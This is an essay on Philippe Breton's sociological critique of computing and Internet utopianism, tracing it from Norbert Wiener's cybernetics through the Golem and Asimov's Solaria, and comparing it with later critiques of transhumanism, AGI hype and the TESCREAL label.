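# Philippe Breton's critique of computing utopianism and what it means for debates about AI risk

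## Who is Philippe Breton, and where does he think computing utopianism came from?

Philippe Breton (born 1951) is a French sociologist and anthropologist of communication. He worked in Strasbourg as a researcher at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, and wrote first about the history of computing, then about the beliefs people attach to computers, then about argument and democratic speech. His central thesis is about computing utopianism, the belief that computers and networks will by themselves bring about a better society. Breton traces this belief to the 1940s, and above all to the American mathematician Norbert Wiener.

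Breton's first book, *Une histoire de l'informatique* (1987), is a history of computing with little engineering in it. The historian of science I. Bernard Cohen reviewed it in 1990 and had nothing good to say. David Bade, Breton's English translator, writes in his short introduction *Philippe Breton* that Cohen had expected technical innovations and got the social, political and ideological views of the men who made the field. Cohen's complaint accurately describes what Breton went on to do. *L'utopie de la communication* (1992) asks why communication became such a high value after the Second World War. *À l'image de l'Homme* (1995), "in the image of man", places artificial intelligence in a line of artificial creatures that begins with the Golem. *Le culte de l'Internet* (2000) treats enthusiasm for the Internet as a new form of religion; Litwin Books published Bade's English translation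 in 2011. Breton then turned to what he thought this enthusiasm put at risk. *Éloge de la parole* (2003) praises speech, *parole* in French, by which he means using words to argue and to express oneself as well as to inform. *L'incompétence démocratique* (2006) looks to a crisis of speech for the source of the malaise in politics.

Both sides of this work won prizes in France. An association of French computer scientists gave one to the first book in 1988, and ten years later the Académie des sciences morales et politiques gave another to *La parole manipulée*, on the manipulation of speech. English-language readers hardly noticed Breton, and Bade found only one English periodical that had reviewed *Le culte de l'Internet*.

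### The tool and the talk around it

Breton criticises the promises and justifications that surround a technology, which he calls the *discours d'accompagnement*, or accompanying discourse. He does not object to computers or networks themselves. In *Les autoroutes de données* (1996), a talk at a computing institute in Namur, Belgium, he called the "information highways" of the day a formidable tool. He directed his criticism at the intellectuals and politicians who take it upon themselves to legitimise the engineers' work, not at the engineers.

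Breton's example was a January 1994 speech by Al Gore, then US Vice President, who said the new networks would entertain, inform, educate, promote democracy, save lives and create jobs. Breton remarked that an engineer who received such a list of orders ought to be worried. The list mixes what is useful with what is just, and a tool can only be expected to provide what is useful.

Breton did not think such excessive expectations were unique to computers. Rhetoric, the technique of persuasive speech, dates from the fifth century BC, and for a long time people expected it to change society and even the idea of truth. In Breton's account, it was Aristotle who brought rhetoric back to being just a very useful tool. Breton dates only the modern content of these expectations to the 1940s.

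### Wiener's communication society, step by step

Wiener (1894–1964) founded cybernetics, the science of control and communication in animals and machines. He presented it in *Cybernetics* (1948) and then, for general readers, in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). Breton draws a social doctrine from these writings. His critics attack particular steps in it, so those steps need to be considered separately.

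In Breton's account, Wiener's argument starts from entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. An isolated system drifts towards disorder, and Wiener believed that the same drift threatens the human world and that information holds it back. In *À propos du « monde solaire » d'Asimov* (2000), an article built around a science-fiction novel, Breton writes that for Wiener, information was the strict negative of entropy, and entropy included noise, disorganisation and violence. Wiener even identified entropy with the devil.

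Some of this rests on real mathematics. In 1948 Wiener and the engineer Claude Shannon each defined a quantity of information for use in communications engineering. The less probable a message, the more information it carries. For a source whose messages have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, Shannon's average is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which has the same form as the entropy of statistical physics. Even physicists dispute how far the likeness goes. Triclot, in *Information et entropie. Un double jeu avec les probabilités*, compares Wiener's version of the analogy with that of the physicist Léon Brillouin and attributes their differences to two interpretations of probability, as what an observer knows or as how often something happens. The formula has nothing to do with violence between people under either interpretation. Wiener made that extension in his social thought, as Breton describes it, without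 any equation to support it.

Breton attributes to Wiener the sentence that society is wholly contained in the messages that circulate within it, and suggests inscribing it on the gateway to the information highways. If society is its messages, and disorder destroys societies, then better communication is the way to keep them from destroying themselves. Wiener was writing between 1942 and 1948, and Breton reads his proposal as an answer to war, totalitarian rule and barbarism.

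Badir's review of *L'utopie de la communication* (*Lectures*, 1994) summarises Breton's explanation of why people listened to Wiener. The genocide of the Jews, Hiroshima and the gulag had discredited the nineteenth century's faith in progress, and such crimes seemed possible only because the perpetrators had hidden them. Communication therefore became a "post-traumatic" value, and secrecy became suspect. Wiener's science then offered a way to regulate society through communication, and the rapid spread of new media made this look practicable. In the Asimov article, Breton calls the programme libertarian, because Wiener aimed it against economic liberalism, fascism and the "churches", and because under it networks would take over from the state and the other institutions that had regulated common life.

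### The person without an interior

The last link concerns the human being. If a society is its messages, then its members are those who send and receive them. Breton calls this figure *l'homme sans intérieur*, the person without an interior, a phrase from the subtitle of *L'utopie de la communication*. Badir describes this new human being as an ability to communicate and manage an image, with no soul and almost no body. Such a person and society are transparent to each other.

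The idea comes from Wiener's method as well as his hopes. Collet (2008), in *Du Golem de Prague à celui de Rehovot*, discusses a 1943 paper that Wiener wrote with Arturo Rosenblueth and others. Experimental science ordinarily opens a thing up to see how it works, but the paper proposed a behavioural method that records only how an object and its surroundings affect each other. For example, a heater warms a room until the thermostat switches it off, then the room cools and the cycle starts again. One can describe this cycle without opening either device. Wiener extended the approach to a laboratory cat. If somebody built a synthetic cat that behaved in every respect like a born one, then on the behavioural view the two would be the same kind of thing, since both match one model of what a cat does, and degrees of complexity in behaviour would replace the line between the living and the inert.

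Collet reports that Wiener ranked the behavioural view as a higher level of understanding, so he treated it as more than a convenient method. Breton's case would be weak if Wiener had only ignored a thing's inside for the purposes of study, because one can do that without believing that it has no inside.

Breton calls interiority a metaphor. In his history, people in the Hellenistic Greek world began to picture themselves as individuals, each with a consciousness "deep inside". The Stoics contributed the discovery that one can control one's own representations, and Christianity, through Saint Augustine, added the idea of an inner being alone with God. For centuries this inwardness went together with duties to the city, under the names of wisdom and virtue. So when Breton says that the interior is disappearing, he means that this way of picturing oneself is losing influence. He cites the psychologist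 Sherry Turkle, who observed in the 1980s that metaphors from information processing were displacing Freud's unconscious in North America.

He does not blame the machines for it either. In the same article, he rejects the claim by Nicholas Negroponte, head of the MIT Media Lab, that the Internet was creating an entirely new social fabric, which he considers naive determinism. Individualism was advancing long before 1945. The discourse that accompanied the machines joined this existing movement and, Breton suspects, sped it up.

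### A model of society before the machines

Breton argues that the information highways began as a new model of society, and that the techniques for realising it came afterwards. This reverses the usual assumption that engineers invent a device and everybody else then copes with the consequences. Wiener had described the networks before anyone could build them. In Breton's phrase, the society of the 1990s was carrying out "the future of the 1940s", which belonged to a world that had since vanished.

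Breton's chronology is loose if taken literally. He says that Wiener made his proposal well before the computer appeared, but the first electronic computers were running by the mid-1940s. His claim holds up better for networks. He points out that the one large computer network of the mid-1950s was SAGE, the American air-defence system, which was a military secret. A novelist who described a whole planet living through its screens therefore cannot have been describing anything he had seen.

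Breton also acknowledges an older source for computing utopianism, the ideal of the network, which goes back to Saint-Simon, a French social theorist of the early nineteenth century. He writes that liberalism soon caught up with Wiener's libertarian project, partly through this ideal. On this account, networks were first tied to a theory of information and a new picture of the person in the 1940s. Breton has since applied this genealogy to later slogans. In *La "société de la connaissance"* (2005), he argues that the "knowledge society" is the post-war "communication society" under a new name, with knowledge reduced to science and science to information.

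### From the Golem to artificial intelligence

*À l'image de l'Homme* goes back much further than Wiener, to the Golem, a man of clay in Jewish legend. In the Prague version, which Collet retells in a study that draws on Breton's book, Rabbi Loew writes the word "truth" on the Golem's forehead and puts a paper bearing the name of God in its mouth. The Golem works for him and defends the ghetto. One Friday the rabbi forgets to take the paper out for the sabbath, and the Golem runs wild until he tears the paper from its mouth.

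Breton is interested in how many such stories there are and how much they share. Nearly every culture has them, and the makers use ordinary materials: clay for the Golem, wood for Pinocchio, and ivory for Galatea, the statue that the sculptor Pygmalion loved. Since the material cannot explain what is special about the creature, Breton looks for the explanation in the maker's idea of what a human being is. The book's conclusion left Bade "in a state of shock", and Bade describes it as an analysis of the ideas of the human behind successive projects for artificial life. A maker who thinks of man as clay that a divine word has brought to life will imagine a Golem. Collet follows the series through automata, corpses that medicine revives and electrical robots to HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has no human shape, and hardly needs one once people have come to think of themselves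 as the messages they exchange.

Breton therefore puts the computer in the same family. He argues that the parallel between person and machine is implicit in early cybernetics and explicit in AI research. He adds that whenever the field gets a result, the result paradoxically stops counting as artificial intelligence, because it turns out to matter for some other reason. As a result, the image of AI stays ahead of whatever anyone has built. He also thought some people had an interest in keeping it there. Coulombe (2007), in *Le sismographe et l'automate*, quotes a passage in which Breton says that advertisers and laboratories seeking funding use much of their rhetoric about AI to blur the line between the real and the projected.

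This account has weaknesses. Similarities among stories do not establish that one led to another, though there is at least some connection here, since Wiener liked to present himself as a spiritual descendant of Rabbi Loew and called his last book on the subject *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964). The Prague legend is also more recent than it sounds. Collet, following Moshe Idel, dates its best-known version to the early nineteenth century, though Golems appear in much older Jewish texts. Breton also sometimes moves from what people imagine about machines to what machines can be. In *Création et mémoire* (1992), he argues that computer "memory" is in no way comparable with human memory, so one can credit a machine with creation only by misusing words. Because this argument is about the meaning of "memory" and "creation", no performance by a computer could refute it, and it gives no basis for predicting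 what computers will do.

### Was Wiener a utopian at all?

Several readers of Wiener disagree with Breton's portrait of him. Martin (2014), in *Norbert Wiener*, looked for the utopia in *Cybernetics*, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, *God & Golem, Inc.* and two letters, and found a pragmatic and rather gloomy man. On her reading, Wiener saw a choice between using the new machines for a society without hierarchy, in which information circulates freely, and using them for the market and the military. He thought the second outcome much more likely. He expected computers to do to brain work what the industrial revolution had done to manual work, with an economic crisis to follow, and he also warned about automated weapons.

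Martin's reading also weakens the link between entropy and communication, and makes it hard to see Wiener as a prophet of the global network. In her account, Wiener held that every system, including a society, eventually runs down, and that information only helps it last longer. He also doubted that more information was enough to keep a society stable. He thought small communities were more stable than large ones because their members correct one another directly, while large societies circulate far more information without becoming correspondingly stable.

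Other scholars share her view. The historian Ronan Le Roux, whom she quotes, complains of caricatures of Wiener's social thought. The philosopher Terrell Ward Bynum finds in Wiener a practical method for ethics, which is to ask how a technology affects human values, identify the problems, and look for better uses. Armand Mattelart, a historian of the information society, traces part of modern technocratic thinking back to Wiener but sees nothing utopian in him.

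Martin and Breton are partly addressing different questions. Martin asks what Wiener expected to happen, while Breton asks what model of society Wiener put into circulation. Wiener could have offered a model and still expected it to fail. Martin grants that the hope of a horizontal society appears briefly in the texts and that later activists took it up, while scientists, politicians and journalists took up the idea of a communication society. But she has the stronger argument about Wiener himself, because Breton told his Namur audience that Wiener proposed to reorganise society around communication, when Wiener had presented this as one option in a choice.

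Neither Breton nor Martin proves much about Wiener's influence. Breton said that Internet users, hackers and Steve Jobs claimed Wiener as their authority, while Martin says that such claims are rare or non-existent among activists. Somebody could settle this by collecting what these people wrote, but neither of them does. In *La « société de l'information »*, Sefiane (2015) makes the related complaint that writers treat the cybernetic origin of the information society as self-evident and seldom examine it.

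Badir wrote that Breton's theory explains a thing and its opposite, a problem that better scholarship on Wiener would not solve. Breton argues that endless communication disorients people so much that they turn to movements with simple, exclusionary values, but also that convictions no longer govern modern people. Both can hardly be true of the same people at the same time, and Breton does not say when to expect which.

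If Martin is right about Wiener, Breton can no longer trace computing utopianism to a founder who wanted the new society and whose heirs built the machines for it. The origin would instead be a pessimist who described society as a traffic of messages, and more cheerful people who kept the description and dropped the pessimism. Most of Breton's later argument could survive this change, because it concerns the believers much more than the founder. The promises he collected in the 1990s are on record whoever first inspired them, the idea of a person without an interior owes more to the method of 1943 than to Wiener's hopes, and the Golem book rests on separate evidence.

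## Why does Breton call it a religion, and what does he say it costs?

The believers Breton had in mind in *Le culte de l'Internet* (2000) included some of the best-known authors of the 1990s. Pierre Lévy, a French philosopher, expected a "collective intelligence" to form out of connected computers. Negroponte forecast that people would meet in digital neighbourhoods where physical space played no part. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, published a guide to the future in 1995. Breton called the theorists among them "theologians of the Internet", as Besnier (2002) notes in *La société de l’information ou la religion de l’insignifiance*.

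In *Three attitudes toward the Internet*, an excerpt from the English translation, Breton distinguishes believers from other people who like the Internet. The believers are "Internet-for-everything" militants who recruit for a new cult, sometimes without knowing it. He writes that they appear to be the majority, though this is an impression rather than a count. Technophobes, who are hostile to all technology, oppose them with quiet passive resistance, and he thinks there are more technophobes than one would suppose. A third group holds that a rational use of technology can bring progress under certain conditions. Breton sympathizes with this group, though he admits that its position is still undeveloped and rests on humanist values that are partly in crisis.

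### What makes it a cult

Breton told an audience in Namur in 1996 that when network users spoke of a "global village" or a "community", one should give those words their full meaning. He heard in them a promise to reunite people who have become separate individuals and to return them to a mythical first state, which he compared to Genesis. The network would also let everyone reach everyone directly, without newspapers, broadcasters or institutions in between.

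Lévy fits this description well. Riondet (2007), in *La célébration communicationnelle*, quotes him contrasting the "angelic character" of the virtual world with the "dark regions of domination", and one of Lévy's chapters is titled "The rise towards the Noosphere". The noosphere comes from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit who expected evolution to draw human minds together into a collective layer of thought. Not all promoters of the Internet talked like this. In Namur, Breton also quoted the American software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who said that life in the information flows was going just as Thomas Jefferson would have wanted, with individual liberty first and a concern for pluralism and diversity. Breton took this as an invitation to stop being a separate individual. Kapor did mention a spirit of community, but his praise of pluralism is hard to reconcile with Breton's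 reading.

Breton also had a practical objection to direct communication. He did not dispute that news got past the army's censorship over the Internet during the coup in Moscow. But during the Zapatista uprising in Mexico, academics around the world received desperate messages from a colleague in an occupied town about torture, massacres and overflowing hospitals, and they alerted their media and governments. According to Breton, journalists who later reached the area found no trace of any of it. He concluded that intermediaries also filter and vouch for what they pass on, and that without them rumour could outweigh information. These two examples can't show which outcome is more common, but the Zapatista case is enough to refute the claim that removing intermediaries is always a gain.

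A religion of this kind also has an evil. For Wiener it was entropy, and Breton thinks violence has taken its place. In the Asimov article he argues that the Christian and Buddhist values then reviving in the United States treated all violence as evil and every kind of conflict as violence. He thinks Europeans are just as anxious to avoid destructive violence but still regard contest as a normal part of discussion and social life. To someone who thinks all conflict is evil, a network that carries information between people who never touch can look like a deliverance. Breton hypothesizes that the Internet had therefore become the object of a cult in the literal sense, a new form of religiosity.

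The national part of this explanation is the weakest, since Lévy and Teilhard both wrote in French. Breton says that American values had spread with American influence, which may help explain Lévy but hardly explains Teilhard.

Breton adds that believers "often cannot even imagine" another way of seeing the matter. This alone proves little, because people who hold any dominant view may find it hard to think of another, and Breton calls theirs a "dominant ideology" in the same sentence. His case for the word "cult" is better when he takes three features together: the believers expect salvation, they know what evil it will save them from, and they treat doubt as incomprehensible. Those features make up a secular religion, a system of belief that works like a religion without necessarily having a god.

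### The planet Solaria

Breton's fullest illustration is Isaac Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun* (1957). He turned to science fiction because, according to surveys he cites, it was the most widely read genre among people who worked with computers, and because he believes such stories fed the imagination of those who created the Internet.

In the novel, Elijah Baley, a detective from Earth, arrives on Solaria, a planet with no cities and, in Breton's description, no state. Each inhabitant lives alone on a vast estate, surrounded by robots, and talks constantly to others by "stereo-vision", which puts a three-dimensional image of a distant person into the room. Two people can dine together this way, with the table seeming to continue from one house into the other. Solarians call this "viewing" and distinguish it from "seeing" somebody in person. When Baley protests that he can see the woman he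 is talking to with his own eyes, she replies that he sees only an image, and that the two are as different as black and white.

Solarian society is organised around a taboo on meeting in person. One Solarian believes he can bear to have Baley in the room, but his nerves give way almost at once at the thought that they are breathing each other's air. Solarians expect the taboo to bring peace, because people who never meet cannot physically fight. Breton takes this to be the founding principle of the whole line of thought. In this view, the information society would be the first human society free of violence, and everything before it would count as prehistory.

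In Namur he even called Solaria a society without murders, which is odd because Baley is there to investigate one. In the later article Breton himself quotes a conversation about how a doctor examined the corpse by stereo-vision. He also uses J. G. Ballard's story "The Intensive Care Unit". Ronald E. Day (2011), in *Introduction to Philippe Breton’s The Culture of the Internet*, recalls that its characters, a family who have known each other only through television, resort to patricide and matricide when they meet in person. Neither novelist was simply recommending the bargain, and Breton acknowledges that Asimov mixed criticism with praise. He uses Solaria mainly as a plan of the society that the believers want, to work out what they would have to give up.

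### The body, speech and judgment

The first loss is the body, because if meeting makes people violent, the body is the part of a person that causes the trouble. Solarians regard sex as animal and produce their children artificially. They don't mind appearing naked by stereo-vision, since the other person sees only an image. Young children still have to live in groups. One Solarian compares this stage to the gills an embryo has for a while, and an expert hopes children will no longer need it in three thousand years.

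Breton saw a milder version of this attitude in the advertising of the 1990s, which promised people they could do things "without leaving home". He was surprised that so few people asked whether this was an ideal. In this view, he said, the body no longer serves any purpose, yet something in communication involves the body and a virtual presence cannot satisfy it. He did not say what that something is, and his argument needs an answer, because a person may well shop from home to have more time for friends.

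The loss of speech is harder to explain. Solarians have perfect sound and pictures, and Baley's dispute about viewing and seeing takes place over the network, so the equipment does not prevent argument. The obstacle is the control each person has over the others. Breton states the rule of the new individualism from the user's side: the other person must be there when I want, in a form I control, and in the part of my territory that I assign. Information passes easily under this rule, but argument is a contest, and an opponent who can be switched off cannot press an objection. Expression suffers because it is too close to the body. Breton thought that exchanges on the Internet were already quick, reactive and not very engaging, as one would expect.

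Bade finds the same problem in how information science treats language, as packets to send and receive. He writes that people use language to debate, misunderstand and dominate one another, but that a technical system built on rules and instructions contains no argument. He considers this absence of argument already political.

Some of Breton's real-life examples are less convincing than the novel. For example, Gates recounted how he and a woman in another city used to go to the cinema "together". They picked a film showing at the same time in both places and talked by mobile phone on the way there and back. Breton presents this as a glimpse of "desynchronising interactive individualism", in which people deal with each other at a distance and each on his own schedule. But the two already lived in different cities, and their plan depended on seeing the film at the same time.

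Judgment, in the sense of deciding with others what is right, declines on Solaria because people rarely need it. Machines supply the food and energy, and everyone is sovereign on a private estate, so there are few decisions to make in common and little need for collective government. Solarians have no occasion for the civic duties that once went with inwardness in Breton's history. The argument holds for Solaria, but it depends on the robots and the empty land at least as much as on the network, since people who talk by screen would still have to make decisions together if they shared a water supply.

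Breton pointed to Negroponte's idea of a newspaper with a print run of one. An electronic agent would read every paper, follow every broadcast and compile a summary for a single reader, mixing the headlines with news of the reader's acquaintances and travel plans. The French translation called it "Mon Monde" ("my world"). Breton objected that such a reader would never again come across anything unexpected. In his later article on the "knowledge society", he adds that opinion is no longer accepted as a legitimate way of knowing. That devalues politics, because citizens deliberating about what to do have only opinions to work with.

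### Leaving politics to the technicians

Breton thought politics was already losing ground. The intellectuals and politicians who promoted the information highways often announced the end of politics as a way of running society. They assumed that a technical revolution would bring about a political and social one. Breton replied that expecting technology to change society excuses people from pursuing political change, so talk that sounds modern has a conservative effect. For example, Al Gore promised that the network would promote democracy, but a government that counts on this has less reason to reform its elections. Relying on technology for social change also gives technicians a task that is much too heavy for them.

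As a remedy, Breton asked his listeners to "secularise" their judgment of the technology by separating what is useful from what is just. Engineers can establish whether electronic mail is faster and cheaper than the post, but it is for citizens to decide whether everyone should have it and who should pay. He disagreed with the argument that a little utopianism does no harm and may help a new technology find its place. He thought inflated hopes make this harder, because they prevent people from judging what the tool really is.

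Breton's political claim is about behaviour, but he gave his audience no evidence that enthusiasts for the networks took less part in politics than other people. The hackers he described in the same talk are evidence against it, because they broke into systems out of a political belief that communication is a right and should be free. The claim is more plausible for people in office, who can make promises about technology instead of passing laws.

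### A religion, or a New Age mixture?

Riondet, who works on communication at the Université de Haute-Alsace, accepts much of Breton's description but rejects the word "religion". Lévy called his own thinking an "atheology" of communication. Riondet sees it as a home-made gnostic paganism, and she credits Breton with showing this, since she thinks what he calls a cult is really a New Age mixture. The French publisher's cover text, which Litwin Books translated in *New book* (2011), supports her on this point by listing Teilhard, Zen Buddhism and New Age philosophies as the ingredients.

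How much the objection matters depends on the definition of religion. If a religion must have a god, most enthusiasm for the Internet was not religious, though Krüger, who studied religious readings of the Internet from the mid-1990s on, found people who saw it as the first step towards a divine entity made up of the collective human mind. Breton's own idea of religion is looser. Besnier points to a passage in *Le culte de l'Internet* that quotes Philippe Chanial, for whom the religion of the network is more the bond that a community requires than a mystical need. A person can belong to this kind of religion without any fixed doctrine, and while regarding God as out of date.

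Riondet argues that if religion is defined in this looser way, as whatever fulfils a certain function in society, it will change its form but never disappear, so it is useless to call for a secular order that has done away with it. This doesn't undermine Breton's advice in Namur, because people can separate the useful from the just without giving up any belief. But the advice is less convincing as a cure for the cult. According to the cover text, the cult grew during a political crisis, while monotheism and humanism were losing influence. If so, people turned to the Internet for something they had lost elsewhere, and separating the useful from the just will not restore it.

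### From the talk to the practice

Besnier admired Breton's work but raised a more serious difficulty. Years earlier, he had questioned the ambitions of artificial intelligence, which seemed to him to repeat those of the most extravagant metaphysics. Some specialists answered that they had no idea what he was talking about, and that they only tinkered with machines and improved them to make work and daily life easier. He expected the people who build websites and databases to be just as unmoved on hearing that the Internet awakens religious longings. Besnier left open how far an ideology affects the technical activity it surrounds, but the case of Bill Joy, a programmer who had come to fear the world he helped to create, inclined him to think the two are connected.

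Breton could accept the specialists' answer, since he had aimed his criticism at the people who speak on the engineers' behalf. The answer is harder to reconcile with his three losses. These are losses in how people live, so people suffer them only if the talk changes what engineers build or what users do. Because he rejects technological determinism, Breton cannot say that the machines cause the losses by themselves. The talk must also play a part, by influencing how people use and picture the machines.

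That is plausible, but the evidence in the Asimov article consists of promoters' books, histories of the individual and a novel. Breton's anthropological study of early computer users, *La tribu informatique*, was published in 1990, before the public took up the Internet. To support his claims about the three losses, he would have to compare people who use networks heavily with similar people who do not, and find out how often each group meets others, argues with them and takes part in common decisions. Breton concedes at the end of the article that sociological inquiry has yet to measure the risks. The review *Philippe Breton, L'Utopie de la communication* had already described his earlier book as an essay that delivers a judgment first and then draws on the author's learning to support it.

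Other readers have asked whether Breton is as far from the believers as he thinks. The French site Rhuthmos, in *S. Borel, Et les réseaux sauveront le monde... ?*, presents a 2014 book on the ideology of networks and lists Breton among the critics who, like apologists such as Lévy, start from the assumption that networks are the key to understanding the present world. This criticism has some merit. Breton's warning that the Internet threatens the social bond is urgent only if people are about to move most of their lives onto it, and he took that forecast from the people he was criticising.

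Breton also considered only the harms. Day, who is sympathetic to the book, notes that it does not cover the great benefits networks can bring to research, learning and distant friendships. Gates's evenings at the cinema would count among those benefits too.

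## How does it compare with later critiques of AI hype and transhumanism?

Breton wrote *Le culte de l'Internet* when hopes for technology centered on the Internet. Later critics found similar hopes in transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, and in the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual work that people do. The Quebec sociologist Céline Lafontaine, among the first of these critics, traced the faith in cyberspace back to Teilhard de Chardin, the Jesuit whom Lévy admired, in *Teilhard de Chardin, prophète du cyberespace* (2002). Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, studied the religious pattern in AI researchers' writings in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, tied the pursuit of AGI to eugenics in a 2024 paper on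 what they call the TESCREAL bundle. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected the picture of imminent superintelligence without describing its proponents as religious.

| Critic | Belief criticised | Who holds it | Harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breton | Networks will bring a society without violence | Theorists and promoters of the Internet | People lose bodily presence, argument and common judgment | Promoters' texts, history of ideas, a novel |
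| Lafontaine | Technology continues evolution and will unite all minds | Lévy and other thinkers of cyberspace | Democracy loses the idea of an autonomous person | Their books, read beside Teilhard's |
| Geraci | Minds will leave the body for a machine paradise | Some well-known AI researchers and their readers | He describes more than he accuses | Popular science books, fieldwork |
| Gebru and Torres | AGI will bring utopia, or extinction if it goes wrong | Founders and funders of AI companies, and several linked movements | Unsafe products, discrimination, companies that escape responsibility | Leaders' writings, investigative reporting, histories of eugenics |
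| Narayanan and Kapoor | Superintelligence will soon escape human control or transform everything | Optimists and pessimists about AI alike | Policies that concentrate power | History of earlier technologies, data on AI adoption |

Lafontaine cites *Le culte de l'Internet* as an overall analysis of the phenomenon and ends by hoping for an enlightened secularisation of the debate, much as Breton had in Namur. The ideas other critics share with him are better treated as resemblances than as signs of his influence.

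### From Wiener to the posthuman

Lafontaine finds in Teilhard another way for a person to lose their interior. Teilhard described evolution as a rise of consciousness in three stages: the formation of the universe, then of life, then of mind. In his view, all matter has some interior and more complex things have more of it, so a human being is a stage on the way to a union of minds. Wiener's behavioural method left the interior out of the description and Teilhard attributed it to everything, so in both cases it no longer sets one person apart.

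As early as 1949, Teilhard welcomed the new machines of cybernetics as a way to complete the growth of a collective brain, and he also hoped to improve each person's brain anatomically. In the 1960s Marshall McLuhan, a Canadian media theorist and Catholic convert, identified Teilhard's layer of thought with the electronic media. By 2000 Lévy was calling the self "a trick of natural selection".

Lafontaine thinks this faith favours political and economic conservatism because it presents technical change as natural evolution, which people cannot stop by voting. Her examples only partly support this. Lévy treated the market as the source of spiritual unity, but Philippe Quéau, who headed Unesco's information division and drew on Teilhard just as openly, attacked the hold of commerce on the Internet and wanted a common law for the world.

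Her book *L'empire cybernétique* (2004) makes the larger claim that cybernetics gave postwar thought a model of the person as a processor of information, as Robillard (2005) explains in *Céline Lafontaine, L'empire cybernétique*. The model reached the anthropologist Gregory Bateson through the Macy conferences, where cyberneticians met social scientists, and Lafontaine traces it from there into structuralism, systems theory and postmodern philosophy. She describes Bateson's human subject as devoid of all interiority, which is almost Breton's phrase.

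Robillard admired her readings but did not think they could prove her historical hypothesis that private foundations and American military money determined how far cybernetics spread. Comparing two theories can show that they share a concept, but not who funded its spread or whether it would have spread anyway. Breton's account of Wiener's influence has the same gap. Robillard also thought researchers were giving up on imitating human thought after repeated failures, which was reasonable to believe in 2005 but is now plainly wrong.

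*Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* examines "up wing" thought in present-day politics, which treats technology as a way out of the contest between left and right, and out of disputes about values altogether. Breton had heard promoters of the information highways announce the end of politics in much the same way.

### Paradise after catastrophe

Geraci makes a better case than Breton for using the word "religious", because he compares specific features. In Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, believers feel alienated in a world divided between good and evil and expect a new world in which they will have purified bodies. Geraci found a similar sequence in popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in which the mind is trapped in a failing body, intelligent machines will create a new world, and people will enter it by copying their minds into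 computers. An essay from the Social Science Research Council that draws on Geraci identifies another similarity, a period of upheaval that must come before the new Eden.

The believers Breton described expected no such upheaval, because they thought the network would end violence without one. Besides studying books, Geraci did fieldwork at a robotics institute and in the virtual world Second Life. He argued that apocalyptic promises help AI researchers win prestige and funding, as Breton had suspected. But Geraci does not use "religious" as an accusation. A belief may follow a religious pattern and still be true, or harmless, so a critic who thinks it does damage has to show that separately.

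Gebru and Torres center their argument on the pairing of paradise and catastrophe. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* quotes a good example from OpenAI's 2015 founding announcement, which said it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society and equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on Gebru and Torres, adds that fear of the apocalypse has not stopped people from building AGI and instead "animates their quest to develop it first". This claim about motives leaves open whether the danger is real.

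*Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies to the critics by applying their method to them. It traces their talk of millenarianism to theological and ideological disputes of the early and mid twentieth century about determinism and the Christian hope of a golden age before Christ's return. Religious ancestry therefore can't discredit the ideas the critics attack without also discrediting their critique.

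### Seven movements or one creed?

TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and modern cosmists look forward to posthuman minds that settle space, and singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalism here means a community founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky whose members try to reason better. Effective altruists use evidence to do as much good as they can, and longtermists give great weight to the far future.

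Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the two-wave history behind the link to eugenics. The first wave of eugenicists tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. The second, from the 1990s, looked to genetic engineering and biotechnology, which might improve people within a single generation. Transhumanism connects the two waves, because twentieth-century eugenicists first developed it. In Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), Torres calls early transhumanism "eugenics on steroids", since it aimed to transcend the species instead of perfecting it. The biologist Julian Huxley's career supports this history and connects it to Lafontaine's account. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, introduced the English edition of Teilhard's main book, and presided over Britain's Eugenics Society.

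Still, Huxley's beliefs in 1957 do not show what AI researchers believe today, so Gebru and Torres add recent evidence: offensive statements by leading figures, a preoccupation with IQ, and support for Charles Murray, whose writing on race and intelligence they regard as scientific racism. They grant that some people work on AGI without holding any of these views. Because their evidence concerns prominent people, it does not show how common the attitudes are among the rest, a weakness it shares with Breton's guess about the number of believers.

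In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan thinks the label is useful for showing outsiders what Silicon Valley takes for granted. Yudkowsky wants AI research to pause indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay causes deaths, yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will shape the whole future. But Brennan objects that Torres treats these shared premises as one creed, even though many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, quotes Torres's view that effective altruists and those who want to accelerate AI have "more or less identical" visions of the future. That may be so, but people who want the same distant future can still disagree completely about whether to build a particular AI system now.

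Torres, like Breton, speaks of a secular religion. Brennan answers that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that if this is enough to make a religion, religion is fine. That works against a loose definition of religion, but members of the cult Breton described could also hardly imagine another way of seeing things. Brennan has better evidence against this part of the charge. Rationalists and effective altruists argue so much about when to stop following their own premises that they have a phrase for it, "getting off the crazy train". Some accept the case for AI risk but reject the population ethics that often accompanies it. Others work on pandemics and donate a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets.

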